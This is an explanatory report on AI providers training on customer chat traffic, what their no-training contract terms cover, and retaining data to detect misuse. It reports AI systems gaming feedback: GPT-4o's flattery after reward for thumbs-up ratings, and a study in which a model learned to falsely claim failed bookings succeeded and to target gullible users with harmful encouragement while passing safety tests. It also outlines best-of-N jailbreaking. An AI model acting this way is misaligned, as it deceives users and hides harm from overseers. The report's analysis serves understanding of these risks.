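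Besides adding the extra reward for thumbs-up ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked good separately. OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The episode shows that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes, so they may not have been the only cause.

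OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The trial with real users relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These partly measured what the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with users would do well.

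Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when trial results look good. In its first statement on the episode, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

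Ratings can have this effect even if most users prefer honest answers. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 replies agree with a user's false belief, and 40 of those are among the 100 replies with the highest reward. If the provider trains the model to imitate those 100, 40% of the training examples will agree with a false belief, compared with 20% of the original replies, even though most of the examples are honest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among those with high rewards.

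### Whether real use is the most relevant training data

The case for training on customer traffic depends on the claims that real use provides the most relevant data, that users' reactions show what is good for them, and that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts users sent to the latest version and one on prompts sent to earlier versions. In a trial with users, the copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement. Data on preferences also goes out of date quickly. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted about 73% of the choices in that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% in later batches. Guessing would get 50%. Simulation is a weak substitute for data from real users because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a person is much harder to simulate than the computer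 they are using.

The objection to training on traffic is that it covers only the requests current users still make. Tarnfield's lawyers stopped uploading scanned leases, so a model trained on their requests would get better at typed leases but not scanned ones. Specialising can also weaken a model's other skills. The seventh version of Meta's character model scored 50.5% on a mathematics test and 66.6% on a coding test, while the general model it was built from scored 68.0% and 86.0%. That version predates the public launch, so training on public traffic can't have caused the drop, but a model trained only on requests to a chat character would risk the same loss.

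Providers don't have to keep the traffic's proportions in their training data. Nie and colleagues capped each character at 3% of the conversations and mixed in general training data. Rebalancing works for tasks that are rare in the traffic, but providers have to find examples elsewhere for tasks that people have abandoned.

### Whether users' reactions show what benefits them

A correction can tell a model something it wouldn't have worked out alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, such as a deleted safety condition or a swapped name, and had models repair them with and without simulated feedback. They also tried real feedback from public chats:

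| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, stronger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, weaker model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real chats, stronger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real chats, weaker model | 26% | 53% |

The results for the planted errors are better evidence than those for the real chats. In the real chats, "fixed" meant only that the new answer did what the user had asked, and the model that judged this agreed poorly with human annotators (κ = 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

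Others have found such feedback too noisy to be very useful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on it improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one, and that when a strong model used the feedback to rewrite an answer, the result was not necessarily better than an answer it wrote from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that such findings are partly due to the use of models as judges. In real chats where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. A provider that relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that its users' corrections were not useful.

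Better judges won't help when the user doesn't know that the model has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models do simulated tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In one setting, simulated customers asked an agent to change their bookings or accounts but couldn't check whether it had. The judge, a separate model, interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

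Bad lessons build up over time. Across 97 two-week runs of a shopping task, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to perform worse at the end (correlation −0.81). In one experiment, three of five models collapsed after their first night because the judge had scored polite disappointment as success. A more careful judge kept four of five close to the best achievable result for two weeks. But it accepted few attempts, and by day 60 those models were no better than models that had judged their own attempts.

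Kongsilp's models were hundreds of times smaller than commercial ones and the users were artificial, so the rates probably won't carry over, but the underlying problem will. A lawyer may sincerely thank a model for a contract review that missed an indemnity clause, and no analysis of her reaction can reveal an omission she didn't notice. A developer whose program crashes finds out within minutes, which is probably why the clearest gains from live use come from coding tools.

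### Whether the benefits outweigh memorisation and manipulation

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, especially text that occurs many times, and reproduce them for other people. Tarnfield sends its system prompt, which is its most valuable text, with each of its 120,000 daily requests. A provider that trained on raw API traffic would therefore train on that prompt more often than on almost any other text.

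Providers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates and identifying details. Nie and colleagues prune near-identical prompts and check for identifying information before conversations go to annotators or into training. However, such filters look for names and account numbers, so they miss legal know-how. The risk also depends on the training method. Echo trains a model to reproduce code that a customer wrote, which makes memorisation a direct concern. Self-distillation adjusts only the tokens in the model's reply, so it should expose less of the customer's text, except where the reply quotes that text.

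Manipulation is harder to filter out. Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it.

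When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to identify them from signs that they were gullible or dependent, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with a model judge worked better, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. The researchers built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they describe some of the settings as unrealistic. The study therefore shows that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen.

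Since then, milder versions have appeared in real products, including GPT-4o's flattery, the goodbyes of Meta's assistant and Composer's broken tool calls. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to potentially harmful conversations in every subject area they checked. A provider that trained on those ratings would reward some of the conversations it most wanted to prevent.

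None of these cases involved a model singling out vulnerable people, but the usual trials would be poor at detecting such targeting. If manipulation raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 50% to 90% among 2% of users, the overall share would rise from 50% to 50.8%, which the provider would see as a slight improvement in the model.

Providers can limit the risks of training on feedback by controlling how much it counts. With the lower weight on hearts, Meta's assistant received about 10% more of them and showed no obvious reward hacking. Han and colleagues also suggest counting hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, so that a model isn't rewarded for being charming but unhelpful. These measures only help with problems the provider has already noticed.

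The balance therefore depends on the product. For a coding tool, the gains are measurable and the user soon finds out if the code doesn't work. For a companion app, the main evidence of benefit is often engagement, which a manipulative model would also increase. Contract review is in between. A lawyer can tell at once that a summary is too long, but may not discover a missed clause for years. Tarnfield's provider could reasonably train on complaints about length and format, and pay experienced lawyers to write training examples showing which clauses matter.

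## What promises not to train on customer data cover

Tarnfield's provider would need permission to train on those complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' prompts and responses by default, and Google promises not to use paying API customers' prompts and responses to improve its products. These promises are worded differently, so they allow the providers to do different things with the same material.

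### The usual terms by plan

OpenAI and Anthropic can train on conversations from personal ChatGPT and Claude plans unless the user opts out. Google's promise not to train on API customers' data covers paid use but not free use.

| Plan | Training by default | Customer's choice | Usual retention | Human review | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes | Opt out in settings | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Possible | OpenAI may train on it |
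| OpenAI API and business plans | No | Opt in | Up to 30 days for API logs | For abuse, support and legal reasons | OpenAI may use it freely |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes | Opt out in settings | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | To enforce rules, or after feedback | Anthropic may train on it |
| Claude API, Team and Enterprise | No | Opt in | 30 days for the API | To enforce rules, or after feedback | Anthropic may train on it |
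| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, except in Europe | Turn on billing | No fixed period in the terms | Yes, without account details | Same as other content |
| Gemini API, paid | No | None needed | No fixed period in the terms | Not for product improvement | Separate terms |

Staff access to customer data can also differ between a company's business products. According to Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, OpenAI's staff may open ChatGPT Enterprise conversations only to resolve incidents, recover a conversation with permission or comply with the law. They may also open stored API data for engineering support and abuse investigations.

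Which terms apply depends on the account a person uses, not on whether they use it for work. A lawyer who pastes a client's lease into her own Claude Pro account does so under consumer terms, even if her firm has an Enterprise contract.

Anthropic used to exclude consumer chats from training. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reported that the company was asking every user to decide by 28 September 2025 whether to allow it. Deleted and incognito chats are still excluded, as are files in connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies text from those files into the chat. But a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lets Anthropic train on conversations that users submit as feedback or that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has opted out.

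Terms for businesses have changed as well. OpenAI's *Business Terms* ruled out using customer content to develop or improve its services, with no exceptions. The *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, which replaced them on 31 May 2025, allows such use if the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI's API documentation had already described such an opt-in, so the new wording probably brought the contract into line with what the company was doing.

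### "Develop or improve" and "train models"

OpenAI's business agreement covers the use of customer content in two sentences. The first allows OpenAI to use it only to provide the services, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The second rules out using it to "develop or improve" the services unless the customer explicitly agrees. This wording dates from May 2025. The current version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026), an August 2026 article for the legal website Lawfare, quotes the second sentence in the same form.

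In November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contained a shorter promise: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content means inputs and outputs, as it does at OpenAI. On its own, this clause doesn't restrict any use of customers' prompts other than training.

However, both contracts treat customer content as confidential information, which the recipient may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. These confidentiality clauses, which Dinneen and Vagle don't discuss, also limit disclosure. They matter most at Anthropic, because its training clause is so narrow.

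How much these terms add depends on how one reads "rights" and "obligations". Anthropic disclaims any rights it receives to customer content, so on a strict reading it can do little more than run the service and enforce its rules. On a looser reading, it can also study traffic, because that is part of running a service well. Both contracts send most disputes to arbitration, which rarely produces public rulings, so customers may never find out which reading is correct.

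### Six hard cases

The table applies both contracts to six uses, assuming that the customer hasn't given permission. These are plausible readings, not settled law.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Building a benchmark from customers' prompts | Not allowed | Unclear: not training, but probably a breach of confidentiality |
| Training a safety filter on customers' content | Unclear: it prevents abuse but also improves the service | Not allowed: a filter is a model |
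| Adjusting the provider's own system prompt after studying conversations | Not allowed | Unclear: not training, but possibly a breach of confidentiality |
| Counting requests by industry | Allowed from account data, unclear from content | Allowed from account data, unclear from content |
| Publishing summaries of large groups | Unclear | Unclear |
| Planning a product from the counts | Probably allowed with usage metadata, unclear with labels | Probably allowed with usage metadata, unclear with labels |

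Suppose a provider copies 500 of Tarnfield's lease questions to test a candidate model. Dinneen and Vagle doubt that OpenAI's ban clearly covers benchmarks or internal models, because these may not count as "Services". But the list of permitted purposes largely rules out such uses, because OpenAI doesn't need to test an unreleased model on Tarnfield's questions to serve Tarnfield, obey the law or stop abuse.

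Running the same benchmark at Anthropic wouldn't count as training, because it doesn't change a model's internal settings. The company could use the scores to choose between two versions of a model, and Tarnfield's prompts would then shape the product without any training on them. Tarnfield would have to rely on the confidentiality clause.

Anthropic's clause is stricter than OpenAI's about using customer content to train safety filters. Most filters are trained models, and the clause isn't limited to models that write text. OpenAI may use content to prevent abuse but not to improve its services, so it's unclear whether it may use content to improve a filter, which would do both.

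A company can improve a product without training the model, most clearly by editing the system prompt. If engineers learned from customers' conversations that a model's answers were too long, they could add a line to the prompt telling it to be brief. This would change the product for every customer without changing the model.

### Whether labels and counts are customer content

The remaining cases depend on whether the promises cover derived data. Anthropic defines outputs as the responses to inputs that its services generate. Dinneen and Vagle point out that a summary or label the customer never receives may not be a "response", and that behavioural patterns and metadata may not be "submissions" either.

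OpenAI's documentation describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content, and it counts output schemas as system data, not customer content. But Tarnfield's software sends its schema to the model with each request, and the agreement defines input as what customers "input to the Services", so Tarnfield could reasonably argue that the schema is customer content.

A provider has to process a customer's content to label it, but may not need the content to use the label later. Suppose the provider's abuse-prevention system labels each request by subject, and in one day it labels 36,000 of Tarnfield's requests "commercial lease". The contract allows the provider to process the text to prevent abuse. A product manager then looks up how many requests got that label. If the label is still Tarnfield's confidential information, the manager has no right to use it this way. If it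 isn't, neither contract clearly forbids it.

Personal data gets some extra protection. OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025) allows it to process personal data only on the customer's instructions. The addendum's rules on de-identified data apply where the customer permits or instructs OpenAI to process data in that form. If leases name their tenants, Tarnfield could argue that OpenAI needs permission even to remove the names and count the leases. But the addendum protects the tenants, and most facts about Tarnfield's own business are not personal data.

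Google is more open about metadata. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) put token counts per prompt, safety-filter triggers and performance measurements in a separate category from prompts and responses. A customer who reads the terms carefully can see that Google's promise not to use paid content for improvement doesn't cover that category.

A version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved in April 2026 has stronger wording. In it, OpenAI also promises not to use customer content to train any models, except in work done solely for that customer, "or otherwise for commercial advantage". That would rule out using federal agencies' prompts to plan a product, though it may still not cover labels or usage metadata.

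### Whether the wording explains what the companies do

Both companies count what business customers do, Anthropic for its Economic Index and OpenAI for its enterprise report. Neither seems to think its contract forbids this. Anthropic tells customers on a help page about Clio that it may share aggregate findings with the public, but its commercial terms don't list that page as part of the contract.

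OpenAI's simulation study used past conversations to test models before release, which seems clearly to count as developing a service. The company's agreement would prohibit this use of business content without permission, which is a good explanation for why the study included no API or enterprise traffic. Another reason may be that customers' own tools and files are difficult to recreate.

Anthropic's narrower promise gives it more room to study API traffic, but doesn't explain all of its choices. The company left API customers out of its 2026 pilot with outside researchers but continued to include their requests in the Economic Index, even though the promise not to train allowed both. Anthropic may have thought that customers would object more if outsiders chose the research questions.

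### How content enters training with permission

Users can give permission to train on their data with one click. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on commercial customers' chats and coding sessions if they explicitly submit feedback or bug reports. This is broader than its August 2025 policy for Claude Code, which ruled out training generative models on submitted transcripts. When a user on a personal plan rates a response, Anthropic stores the entire conversation with the rating, so a thumbs-down on the explanation of one clause in a lease can give the company the whole lease.

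In a business account, the person who clicks to give feedback is usually an employee. Anthropic's commercial terms refer to feedback that the customer provides, but don't make clear whether an employee's click counts as the employer's consent. OpenAI's agreement lets the company use feedback "without restriction or compensation", but defines it only as feedback about the services, so it is unclear whether it includes the attached conversation.

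Customers can also share data in exchange for free use. OpenAI has offered free tokens to some API customers who agree to share their traffic. Google builds the same exchange into the unpaid tier of the Gemini API. If one of Tarnfield's developers tests a prompt there, Google may use the prompt to improve its products, including those it sells to businesses. Human reviewers may read the prompt after Google disconnects it from the developer's account, and Google warns developers not to submit anything confidential.

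A small company could easily miss the exceptions to these rules. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google applies its paid data terms to free use too. Under a 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, all of a developer's use counts as paid for data purposes once billing is active. In its *Gemini Enterprise* terms for the Business Edition, Google extends its promise not to use customer data to improve its products to free trials, but it tells users of the free Starter Edition not to enter confidential information.

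Partner programmes give AI companies the broadest permission to use customer data. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can join the Development Partner Program by changing a setting. Anthropic may then use everything the customer submits in connection with its products, including for training. If Tarnfield joined, it would share its clients' contracts as well as its own prompts. Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for having the rights to what they submit, so Tarnfield would need its clients' permission first.

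Customers can give an AI company rights to their material through features that don't look like data collection. ChatGPT users can publish customised versions of it, called GPTs. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anyone who shares a GPT gives OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use, test, copy and modify its contents, including the instructions. These terms override the business agreement where the two conflict. Tarnfield would have little basis to complain if it published a GPT containing its 60 lease checks and OpenAI tested models on them.

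The chief executives of Microsoft, Salesforce and Palantir have warned businesses that AI providers may use corporate data to build competing products. The Information considers high-level usage data and voluntarily shared chats the more realistic threat. It also notes that the three companies compete with the AI providers, which gives them a reason to frighten customers.

### The Lawfare critique

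Dinneen and Vagle think AI companies have strong incentives to learn from business customers and then compete with them, which they call "replacement through knowledge acquisition". They acknowledge that it is unclear whether any provider is doing this. They also accept that existing no-training clauses probably cover both old and new training methods. Their main objections are that the clauses leave too much out and are hard to enforce.

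Customers can rarely tell whether a provider has broken such a promise, because only the provider knows what data it used. Continual learning, in which a model updates itself from live conversations, would make this even harder. The provider would no longer need to store the data, so an investigator might find no copy of it.

Tarnfield could plant an invented legal term in its requests and ask later models what it means. That might reveal training on its text, but not whether the text had been used to make a benchmark, a label or a count. OpenAI's data processing addendum lets customers audit the company at most once a year, at their own expense and only as far as data-protection law requires. Because the addendum covers only personal data, Tarnfield couldn't use an audit to trace its 60 checks.

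Providers can also change their terms. Anthropic can do so with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of most changes that materially affect customers. Under its May 2025 agreement, most updates don't apply to order forms that both sides have already signed. Dinneen and Vagle worry that a provider with a much better model than its competitors could make customers accept weaker protection. They cite Anthropic's decision not to offer Claude Fable 5 to customers with zero data retention. However, Anthropic gives safety as the reason and doesn't train on the retained data.

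One proposal is for contracts to define customer content to include everything a provider infers or synthesises from a customer's use. Under the same proposal, contracts would list permitted uses, such as counting tokens, and forbid all others, because a list of forbidden uses soon goes out of date as companies find new ways to develop models.

### What a breach would cost the provider

One reply is that the contracts are already stronger than the critique suggests. OpenAI's agreement lists permitted uses in the sentence just before the one Dinneen and Vagle quote. Both companies' confidentiality clauses also limit how they can use customers' confidential information. A provider that copied Tarnfield's four-prompt sequence into its own legal product would struggle to explain how that helped it serve Tarnfield.

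The other reply is that getting caught would be very expensive, though damages would not be the main expense. Anthropic's terms exclude compensation for lost profits and cap most claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose Tarnfield pays a provider with these terms $600,000 a year, and the provider could earn $5 million by training on Tarnfield's prompts. Even if the provider were caught and paid the $600,000 maximum, it would still make $4.4 million.

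If discovery also led other customers to take away $1 billion in business, a 0.5% chance of discovery would cost the provider $5 million on average, which cancels the gain. The real chance is probably higher, because several employees would have to know about the training and any of them could report it. Dinneen and Vagle agree that discovery would substantially damage a provider's reputation, but doubt that this would deter a company that expected not to be caught.

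Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the 12-month cap on damages doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and customers can claim lost profits after a breach of confidentiality. If OpenAI deliberately trained on Tarnfield's prompts, it could owe far more than Tarnfield had paid.

The risk to its reputation strongly deters a provider from secretly training on customers' text, which no provider could defend in public. The deterrent is much weaker in unclear cases. A provider caught using labels to plan a product could reply that its contract allowed this, and customers might have no breach to prove. Reputation also matters less when customers have no other provider to switch to. Dinneen and Vagle accept that providers may not gain that much power if several of them remain competitive, or if open-weight models come close to the best private ones.

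Customers therefore benefit most from clearer wording while they can still switch providers. According to Dinneen and Vagle, AI companies have been willing to offer better data terms once customers learned what other customers had negotiated. OpenAI's federal agreement is public, so Tarnfield could ask for the same ban on using its data for commercial advantage, and ask that the ban also cover labels and counts.

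## Keeping customer data to detect misuse

A provider can store customers' prompts for months without training on them. Providers usually say they do this for safety. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether safety justified overriding customers' zero data retention agreements.

### Attacks spread over many requests

Providers can detect some abuse from a single upload, without looking at what the user did earlier. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material after matching files against known images.

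Other attacks are spread over several requests that each look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security consultant might reasonably ask either question.

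Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and an attacker is three times as likely as any other user to ask each of ten questions. Asking one of them raises the chance that a user is an attacker from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is far too low to justify blocking anyone. If each question counts as independent evidence, asking all ten raises the chance to about 86%, because each question triples the odds and ten triplings multiply them by about 59,000.

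Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 300 has a 78% chance of at least one success. Stolen credentials are another problem, because an intruder with Tarnfield's API key looks like Tarnfield until the contract-review company's account suddenly starts probing computer networks.

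A provider can detect some misuse without storing text. It could detect best-of-N jailbreaking by counting blocked requests per API key, and Anthropic already keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention. It could also keep a running risk score for each account. But a score reflects only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. If investigators learn of a new attack method in July, they need the text from June to find out who had already used it.

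### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic required all prompts and outputs for both to be kept for 30 days on every platform, even for customers with zero data retention. Consumer plans and ordinary business accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data.

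Customers could limit the effect by separating their work into workspaces. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a company with zero data retention can turn retention on for one workspace and leave it off in the others. Tarnfield could therefore have used Fable 5 for its own coding and an older Claude model for clients' contracts. A request to Fable 5 from a workspace without retention returns an error, unless Anthropic has authorised an exception.

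Many businesses chose not to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because they would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. But the company called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

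OpenAI instead committed to keeping zero data retention for eligible API customers, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, and that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

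Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets businesses keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. More than 100 customers helped design the system. Commercial pressure probably mattered too, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* points out.

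OpenAI is further along with its rollout. It began offering Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's standard API documentation now covers the system and refers readers to an appendix of the technical white paper that the company had promised for September.

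Anthropic aimed to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available in the autumn, but in late November its *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the retention rule, still described a phased rollout. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. This temporary exception covers only a customer's own internal applications. Tarnfield sells its software to other companies, so it would need a separate agreement with Anthropic to offer Fable with zero data retention.

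### How the two designs compare

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic or the cloud reseller | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, or the customer in eligible organisations | The customer, if it chooses | The customer can hold a key that OpenAI needs for decryption |
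| What the automated system analyses | Up to 30 days of traffic | A rolling window of traffic | Related requests |
| What the provider receives | Flagged conversations | Not specified; flags go to the customer | The type and severity of the problem |
| Who reviews a flag | A few approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides on penalties |

The middle column shows the system with every option turned on. Customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate choices, so a company could keep its data with Anthropic and choose only fully automated review. DeepLearning.AI expects the 30-day retention period to remain, whereas The Stack reports that customers will apply their own retention policies.

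OpenAI has published more about what it stores. According to Convective, the system saves a request and its response when a safety classifier flags them or a sampling rule selects them. It encrypts the record and writes it to the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is stored, but no copy of the record itself.

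Storing only a sample of requests is better for privacy but could weaken detection. Suppose an attacker asks ten questions that don't trigger a classifier, and the system stores a random 10% of requests. There is only a 26% chance that it stores two or more of the ten. OpenAI could avoid this by sampling whole accounts or series of requests instead of individual requests, or by keeping a label for every request.

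OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for a particular model, with written notice. It then stores that customer's content in encrypted form on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also have staff read content that its classifiers flag. For all customers, it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. The difference between the two companies is therefore smaller than their August statements suggested. Anthropic applied retention to everyone who used certain models and then made exceptions, while OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved customers and can remove it case by case.

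### What encryption adds to a promise

A provider's software can't look for attacks in text it can't decrypt. Even if a provider promises that its employees can't see a customer's data, its systems may still process all of it, as DeepLearning.AI's article emphasises. The customer has to trust both the software and whoever can change it.

Customer-held keys give the customer some control over that access. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains how such keys work in its products generally. The customer keeps a master key in a service of its choice, and OpenAI's systems can't ask that service to encrypt or decrypt data until the customer gives them permission. Withdrawing that permission should block later decryption, but it wouldn't undo anything the software had already done with the text.

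A key alone doesn't limit what the software does once it has permission. Confidential computing can help by running a program in a protected part of memory that even the computer's operator can't inspect. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of exactly which program is running. Tarnfield could then release its key only to a version of the monitoring program that an auditor had checked and that could send out nothing except a category and a severity score.

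In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on such infrastructure, argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit those guarantees. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates. Updates are difficult because detection programs have to change quickly when attackers change tactics, and each new version needs checking before customers can trust it. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by late August, according to DeepLearning.AI's article.

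### Why stored data is a risk even without training

Unlike training, retaining customer data does not change the model, and the provider can delete the stored text on schedule. When Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, it said it had never trained on business data without explicit permission and never would. A company that keeps this promise can still expose its customers to other risks.

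Tarnfield sends 120,000 requests a day, so a 30-day log would contain 3.6 million requests, many with passages from clients' contracts. With zero data retention, someone who broke into the provider's storage would find almost none of this, apart from any flagged content.

Employees could also use the retained data for a purpose other than safety. Anthropic's terms for these workspaces allow access for safety and security purposes, and the company records each time a person accesses the data in a log that reviewers can't alter. These controls should deter a product manager from reading Tarnfield's prompts, but they do less to stop product staff from counting the labels that safety systems produce.

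A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted. These included conversations that users had erased and OpenAI had promised to delete. According to OpenAI, the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because the company had never stored their data.

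OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, although it still had to keep some of what it had already saved. In November, the court ordered the company to give the news publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. Stored conversations can therefore end up with the opposing side's lawyers in a case that doesn't involve the people who wrote them.

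Such an order may still reach logs kept in customers' own accounts. US courts can require a company to produce documents it controls, even if somebody else stores them, so a court might ask whether the provider has the right or the practical ability to retrieve the logs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed this question when DeepLearning.AI's article appeared. Customer storage does give Tarnfield one clear advantage, because anyone who wanted the logs from Tarnfield itself would have to approach it directly, and it could object.

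### Whether retention catches misuse

Anthropic has published good evidence that some abuse can be detected only by looking across accounts. For example, it used Clio to find a spam network in which no individual conversation broke the company's rules.

The evidence on stolen credentials is less detailed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's analysis, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests. This directly supports the safety argument, but without the number of attacks the company caught in other ways or missed, it doesn't show how much retention improves detection.

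Most of Anthropic's published cases provide little evidence about the June rule, which applied only to Fable and Mythos. Every case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, involved a Haiku, Sonnet or Opus model. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos and cites their stronger safeguards as an explanation. But these models had also been available for less than three of the nine months, and the monitoring could have missed some attacks.

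Critics of the rule can also point out that Anthropic was already keeping most business customers' data for 30 days. The rule added traffic from customers with zero data retention, which tend to be large, regulated companies with their own security teams. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how many attacks came through those customers and how many of those attacks a check on each request would have missed.

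OpenAI has released figures on refusing single requests but not on detecting patterns of misuse across them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations and broadened its monitoring of high-risk users, but the post contains no figures for how much misuse either change caught.

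Since September, Anthropic has made an exception that lets eligible customers use Fable with no data retention, which counts against the strictest version of its argument. It evidently considers the risk acceptable for known companies for at least a few months. Its real-time filters still apply to them, and it can withdraw the exception if they misuse the model. That is a reason to treat a bank differently from an anonymous new account, which the June rule did not do.

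### Whether the provider has to hold the data

Both new systems still store text for some time, which supports the claim that detecting misuse requires a history. But they weaken the claim that the provider must hold that history. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that in OpenAI's approach the customer holds the case and the provider holds the alert.

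That arrangement suits attacks in which the customer is the victim. If somebody steals Tarnfield's key, Tarnfield wants to know and is best placed to recognise which requests aren't its own. However, an intruder who has also got into its cloud account might be able to delete the records.

Sending misuse warnings to the customer works badly if the customer is the attacker. A front company warned about its own hacking would learn to be more careful. OpenAI can still act then because it receives the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic hasn't said whether it will receive copies of the flags its system sends to customers. Without them, it would depend on its real-time filters and on checking customers before admitting them.

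Attacks spread over several customers are also harder to detect. If the attacker in the earlier example split his ten questions equally among stolen accounts at five companies, each company's log would contain two, and the chance of an attack estimated from each log would be only 0.09%. A provider with all five logs could in principle combine them if it could tell that the same person asked all ten questions. If it received only alerts, it would probably receive none.

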